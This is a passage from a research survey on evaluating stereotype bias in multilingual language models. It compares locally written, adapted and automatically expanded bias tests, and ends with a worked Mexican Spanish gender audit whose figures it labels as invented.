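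Using a society's own language doesn't guarantee that a model will reflect that society, because multilingual models carry stereotypes from one language into another. Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues call this "stereotype leakage" in *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries* (2025). The choice of human judges also matters. For *StereoTales* (2026), a test of 23 models, researchers translated story prompts by hand into ten languages and adapted them to local cultures, but all 247 people who rated the resulting associations were in the United Kingdom.

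## Proposals for analysing bias language by language

Researchers who study bias outside English largely agree that translating an English test is not enough. They disagree about how much of the test they need to rebuild for each society, and whether anyone can do that for more than a few dozen languages.

### Testing a model in the setting of each language

Researchers use bias scores to infer something they can't observe directly, such as discrimination, from something they can, such as the pronoun a model prefers. Talat, Névéol and colleagues (2022) argue in *You Reap What You Sow* that this connection depends on the society. They write that the idea that parental leave is for mothers is a stereotype in the United States but not in Sweden, where both parents share the leave. They therefore warn against looking for a single bias measure that works everywhere.

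They recommend that researchers say which system behaviours are harmful, how, to whom and why. Researchers should also describe themselves and the people who wrote and labelled a test. Talat and colleagues want tests to go beyond gender and to cover people who face several kinds of discrimination at once. They also ask for datasets that fit each culture and still allow comparison across languages.

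Those last two aims conflict. The more closely a test fits Sweden, the less comparable its score is to that of an American test, and Talat and colleagues don't explain how to achieve both aims. A Swedish test that omits the sentence about parental leave could also miss a problem, because a multilingual model might learn that stereotype from English text and repeat it to Swedish readers. One solution would be to keep such sentences in a separate set that tests for imported stereotypes.

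Gender still dominates the research. Gamboa and colleagues found that of the 106 papers they reviewed, 92 dealt with sexism, 18 included non-binary people and 8 included transgender people. Some of these papers are older than the recommendations, so the figures don't show whether anyone followed them.

### Whether datasets can cover the world's cultures

Ramesh and colleagues also reject direct translation, but they doubt that enough new datasets could ever exist. There are too many cultures, they vary among speakers of the same language, and they keep changing. India and Nepal both have caste systems with shared roots, but the castes and their names differ, so a test written for India would not fit Nepal. Ramesh and colleagues also found no work on bias in text that mixes languages, although many multilingual people write that way.

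They conclude that bias research has to move beyond building one dataset after another, but they don't offer a method to replace datasets, and one of their own recommendations is to build better benchmarks for more languages and cultures. Their other advice is easier to follow. Developers should avoid directly translated data where fairness is critical. They should be careful with methods that train a model in one language and apply it to another without new examples, because similar languages can belong to societies with different values. They should also hire people from several disciplines and cultures.

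Ramesh and colleagues also object to a proposal they attribute to Talat and colleagues, that developers should build systems for use only in specific cultures. They argue that many countries have residents from all over the world, so a system for one country already serves many cultures. The objection is sound, but Talat and colleagues may never have made the proposal. They mention using models only for the languages they were developed for in a passage that criticises current practice as "cultural imperialism". They recommend testing a model in the setting of each of its languages, which doesn't require a separate model for each culture.

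### Tests written from scratch with local speakers

The most direct way to find out which stereotypes exist in a society is to ask people who live there. In *Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)*, Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues (2025) did this with 83 people from 15 Latin American countries, at a two-hour workshop and an online hackathon. Each participant saw a nationality paired with an attribute, such as Brazilians with making strangers feel like family. They rated from 1 to 5 how well known the association was in their region, and could then add another nationality or attribute.

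Every addition went straight into the pool for other participants to rate. The program favoured pairs about a participant's own or nearby countries and pairs with fewer than three ratings. Ivetta and colleagues designed it this way because people starting from a blank page tend to write down the same few well-known stereotypes.

The result was 4,789 associations, about half in Spanish and half in English. Ivetta and colleagues prefer this approach to asking a language model for stereotypes, because a model can only repeat what was in its training text. They also report that existing debiasing methods work less well on their dataset than on older tests, which suggests the older tests don't cover some local stereotypes.

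The evidence for each association is thin, however, since only 1,266 of them (26%) received more than one rating. The largest topic is food and drink, which includes associations that are not prejudices, such as the link between Chile and the cocktail *piscola*. Negative traits make up 7% of the dataset and caused the most disagreement. Participants also rated positive and neutral attributes as better known when these concerned their own group. The dataset is therefore weakest on harmful stereotypes, which are the most important ones for testing bias. The participants were also not typical of their countries, since 92% said they could read and write English.

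Sun got local wording with less work by translating only the search terms used to find Reddit posts, so the 12,000 test items come from posts people wrote in their own language. Because the posts don't match across languages, Sun accepts that the results describe how models behave in particular contexts and can't isolate the effect of language.

### English tests adapted and checked locally

Adapting an existing test saves much of the work of writing one. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (Ruiz-Fernández, Mina and colleagues, 2025) adapts the American test BBQ for Spain, in Spanish and Catalan. The researchers asked people in Spain to report negative stereotypes they had heard or experienced, and received 705 answers with 289 different stereotypes. They counted a stereotype if at least three people reported it, or if two did and at least one of them had suffered from it. They also accepted published evidence,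 from national statistics to blog posts by members of the stereotyped group.

They then sorted BBQ's 234 templates:

| Category | Kept | New target group | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Nationality | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Race and ethnicity | 4 | 23 | 3 |
| Religion | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| All nine categories | 145 | 68 | 21 |

The finished test has 323 templates, some of them new, and they produce 27,320 questions in each language. One added category covers stereotypes about Spanish regions. Because the Spanish and Catalan questions match and concern the same society, a difference between a model's scores in the two languages is unlikely to come from culture, though it could come from the model's poorer command of Catalan.

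Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues criticise MBBQ, the earlier four-language version, because it began with machine translation and covers only stereotypes that all four languages share. Their own survey is a weak point. They contacted associations of minority groups, but participation was unpaid and most answers came from people in majority groups. KoBBQ has stronger evidence because its Korean team asked 100 members of the public about every stereotype.

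Even careful adaptation doesn't make scores comparable across languages. *Your Stereotypical Mileage may Vary*, by Fort and colleagues, extended the French version of CrowS-Pairs to seven more languages and added 11,139 new sentence pairs. It reported that comparing results across languages and cultures was particularly difficult. If one team drops a sentence that makes no sense locally and another replaces the social group it mentions, their scores no longer come from the same sentences.

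Grammatical gender also complicates bias tests. Gamboa and colleagues describe the Icelandic word *hjúkrunarfræðingur* ("nurse"), a masculine noun that Icelanders use for both women and men, although a feminine word also exists. A model's preference for the masculine noun may therefore not show which gender it associates with nursing. Some researchers remove such words, which shrinks the test, while others keep them and warn the reader.

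### Automatic expansion to many languages

Neither approach scales easily to a hundred languages, so some researchers automate most of the work. Of the 124 tests that Gamboa and colleagues examined, 30 relied on language technology to translate sentences, write prompts or fill in templates. For *SeeGULL Multilingual*, a language model proposed the stereotypes. *StereoTales* instead looks for stereotypes in stories that models write, which can reveal associations that nobody had listed. It argues that a test in one language is misleading about both the kinds and the number of harms a model causes in other languages.

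Ramesh and colleagues describe an automatic method, developed by Kaneko and colleagues, that uses existing translated texts to measure gender bias in eight languages. Its scores correlated highly with human judgements of bias. But research on tests of general ability gives reason for caution about translated tests. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) cites a study in which localised tests had a correlation of 0.68 with human judgements, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 for translated ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, warns that developers who rely on translated tests may end up with models suited to unnatural sentences. The test scores of such models would overstate their ability.

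The three approaches compare as follows:

| | Written locally | Adapted and checked | Expanded automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | Ivetta and colleagues | Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, Jin and colleagues | Kaneko and colleagues, *StereoTales* |
| Validity | High if several people confirm each stereotype | High for checked items, but the original test still shapes the topics | Uncertain until local people check the items |
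| Coverage | Local stereotypes in a few societies | Usually one society at a time | Many languages |
| Main expense | Finding people and collecting repeated ratings | Surveys and rewriting by hand | Computing, plus any human checks |
| Comparison across languages | Very limited | Possible only for shared items | Easy to calculate but hard to interpret |

### The case for common tests

If every country had only its own test, a company choosing between two chatbots for customers in Spain and Poland could not easily tell which was safer in both languages. Languages without a research team would have no test, so developers would not have to account for poor results in them. A common test makes such gaps visible. EuroGEST, for example, gave Latvian and Slovak speakers the same kind of evidence about bias as German speakers.

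Common tests also work reasonably well when societies share the content. Thellmann and colleagues checked whether results on translated knowledge tests help predict results on local ones, after accounting for the model's size and command of the language. They clearly helped in four of seven comparisons, gave borderline results in two, and did not help with the test of facts about Sweden.

Stereotypes about women and men may be shared widely enough for a common test. When Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues adapted BBQ for Spain, they kept 28 of its 29 gender templates but only 10 of 55 on race, ethnicity and nationality. KoBBQ showed the same contrast. A reasonable compromise is to use a common set of gender items and a local set for everything else, and to score them separately. Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues label each template as kept, changed or new, so others can already calculate the two scores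 from their test.

The common set would be safest for ranking models within each language. It would be useful to know if the same chatbot does worst in both Spanish and Polish, and comparing rankings doesn't require assuming that a score of 0.6 means the same in both languages.

### Recording decisions and reviewing papers

Gamboa and colleagues want researchers to document the cultural decisions behind a test, since most of the tests they surveyed had no such record. The Spanish test is a useful example. Each template comes with a record of the stereotype, the group it targets and a source showing that the stereotype exists in Spain, so a critic can challenge a single decision without rejecting the whole test.

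Keeping such records takes time, and a well-documented choice can still be wrong. Detailed information about the people who labelled a test can also identify them, especially when a country has only a few participants. Ivetta and colleagues gave each person a random identifier for that reason.

More local tests will be of little use if reviewers dismiss them as too narrow. Barkhordar and colleagues therefore propose that conferences tell reviewers to judge a paper against the scope it claims, and that a language model screen reviews for unfair comments. Their best model missed some unfair comments, so an editor could use its results as a reason to reread a review, but not as the final decision. The scope rule would also support reviewers who ask for tests in other languages when a paper that studies only English makes claims beyond English.

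### An illustrative audit in Spanish: preparing the test

The following example audit is based on the published proposals, but the system and all its results are invented. Suppose a careers website in Mexico uses a chatbot to write short texts about a working day in different occupations.

The auditor begins with the questions that Talat and colleagues recommend. The harmful behaviour is writing about workers as men when the request doesn't specify a gender. It makes women who are looking for work less visible and may suggest to them that a job isn't for them. The auditor also uses this definition to decide what to compare the texts with. The website is supposed to interest people in jobs they don't yet have, so an engineering workforce that is 85% male would not justify texts that are 85% male, although it might for a chatbot that summarises employment statistics.

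Next, the auditor chooses Mexican Spanish. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that models know the culture of Spain better than that of Latin America, and some Latin American countries better than others. Vocabulary also differs, and a plumber is a *plomero* in Mexico but a *fontanero* in Spain. EsBBQ covers Spain, and the 4,156 prompts of *SESGO* cover Latin America in general, so either could supply ideas but not a list of Mexican stereotypes. Talat and colleagues warn that lists of Western professions can leave out jobs that are common elsewhere, so the auditor asks Mexicans to add some, such as *trabajadora del hogar* ("domestic worker"), and ends up with 30 jobs.

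The request to the chatbot must not indicate a gender. *Persona* ("person") is feminine, and *alguien* ("someone") normally takes masculine adjectives. Naming the field avoids both words, as in a request to describe a working day in *enfermería* ("nursing") or *plomería* ("plumbing"). Field names also have grammatical gender: these two are feminine, but *periodismo* ("journalism") is masculine. If most of the masculine names belonged to jobs that people associate with men, the auditor could mistake an effect of grammar for a stereotype, so the auditor balances masculine and feminine names across the groups of jobs.

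The auditor then decides how to count the forms in the chatbot's texts:

| Form | Example | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Two endings | *el enfermero*, *la enfermera* ("the nurse") | By the noun |
| One ending for both genders | *el dentista*, *la dentista* | By the article or adjective |
| Two feminine forms in use | *la juez*, *la jueza* ("the judge") | Both as feminine |
| Feminine form with a second meaning | *la química* ("the chemist" or "chemistry") | Only when it means a person |
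| Masculine plural | *los enfermeros* | Separately, since the group may be mixed |
| No information about gender | *el personal de enfermería* ("nursing staff") | Separately |

Some non-binary speakers use forms in *-e*, such as *enfermere*. The auditor records these too, but a chatbot will probably produce too few to analyse.

### Measuring the default and wording the result

To separate stereotypes from a general masculine default, the auditor needs to know how often the chatbot uses the masculine for jobs that people don't associate with either gender. Mexicans have to identify those jobs before anyone sees the chatbot's texts, so that nobody can sort the jobs to suit the result.

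The auditor asks 100 people about all 30 jobs, to avoid relying on single ratings as the Latin American dataset does. Paying them and recruiting outside universities should reduce the imbalance that Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues found in their survey. Suppose the answers sort the jobs into three groups of ten. The same people then read some of the texts and say whether they imagine a man, a woman or neither. If many readers don't take *el dentista* to mean a man, counting masculine forms overstates the harm.

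The chatbot then writes 20 texts about each job in response to each of three differently worded requests, or 1,800 texts in all. These are the masculine shares among individuals whose gender is clear:

| Request | Jobs associated with women | Neutral jobs | Jobs associated with men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 38% | 74% | 92% |
| Wording 2 | 46% | 81% | 93% |
| Wording 3 | 51% | 85% | 91% |
| Average | 45% | 80% | 92% |

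The masculine default is 80%, the average for neutral jobs. This counts as harm under the definition above, whether or not the chatbot's output also stereotypes particular jobs.

Subtracting percentages would be a poor way to measure the stereotypes, because a share that starts at 80% can rise by only 20 points but can fall by 80. Odds don't have this limit. With $p$ for the masculine share in a group of jobs and $p_0$ for the default, the auditor calculates

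$$\text{odds ratio}=\frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

For jobs associated with men, the odds of a masculine form are 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, about 2.9 times the odds for neutral jobs (0.80/0.20 = 4). For jobs associated with women, the odds are 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82, about 4.9 times lower than for neutral jobs.

As in Kumar's audit, rewording the request within Spanish shows how much of this is noise. The default varies between 74% and 85% across wordings, so the auditor compares the groups separately for each one. The odds are consistently 4.6 to 5.4 times lower than the default for jobs associated with women, but anywhere from 1.8 to 4.0 times higher for jobs associated with men.

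The 1,800 texts also give less certainty than their number suggests. If the chatbot makes nearly every plumber a man, 60 texts about plumbers provide little more information than a few. The auditor therefore draws new sets of ten jobs at random from each group, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ratios thousands of times. If the difference for jobs associated with women appears almost every time, but the one for jobs associated with men often disappears, the auditor would need more jobs to establish whether the second difference is real. Kumar estimated that reliably detecting a gap as small as 0.02 on the 0-to-1 stereotype score would take about 850 items per language.

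The auditor could then write: "In texts about 30 occupations in Mexican Spanish, this version of the chatbot used masculine forms for 80% of people in jobs that 100 Mexican respondents considered neutral, and for 45% in jobs they associated with women. The result for jobs associated with men was inconclusive." The percentages leave out people whose gender was unclear, so the report should also give their number.

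The audit covers one task in one country, so it doesn't support a claim as broad as "The chatbot is biased in Spanish". It also doesn't show that the chatbot is more biased in Spanish than in English, because in English the auditor would have to count pronouns instead. Showing that the texts discourage women from applying would require an experiment with job seekers.
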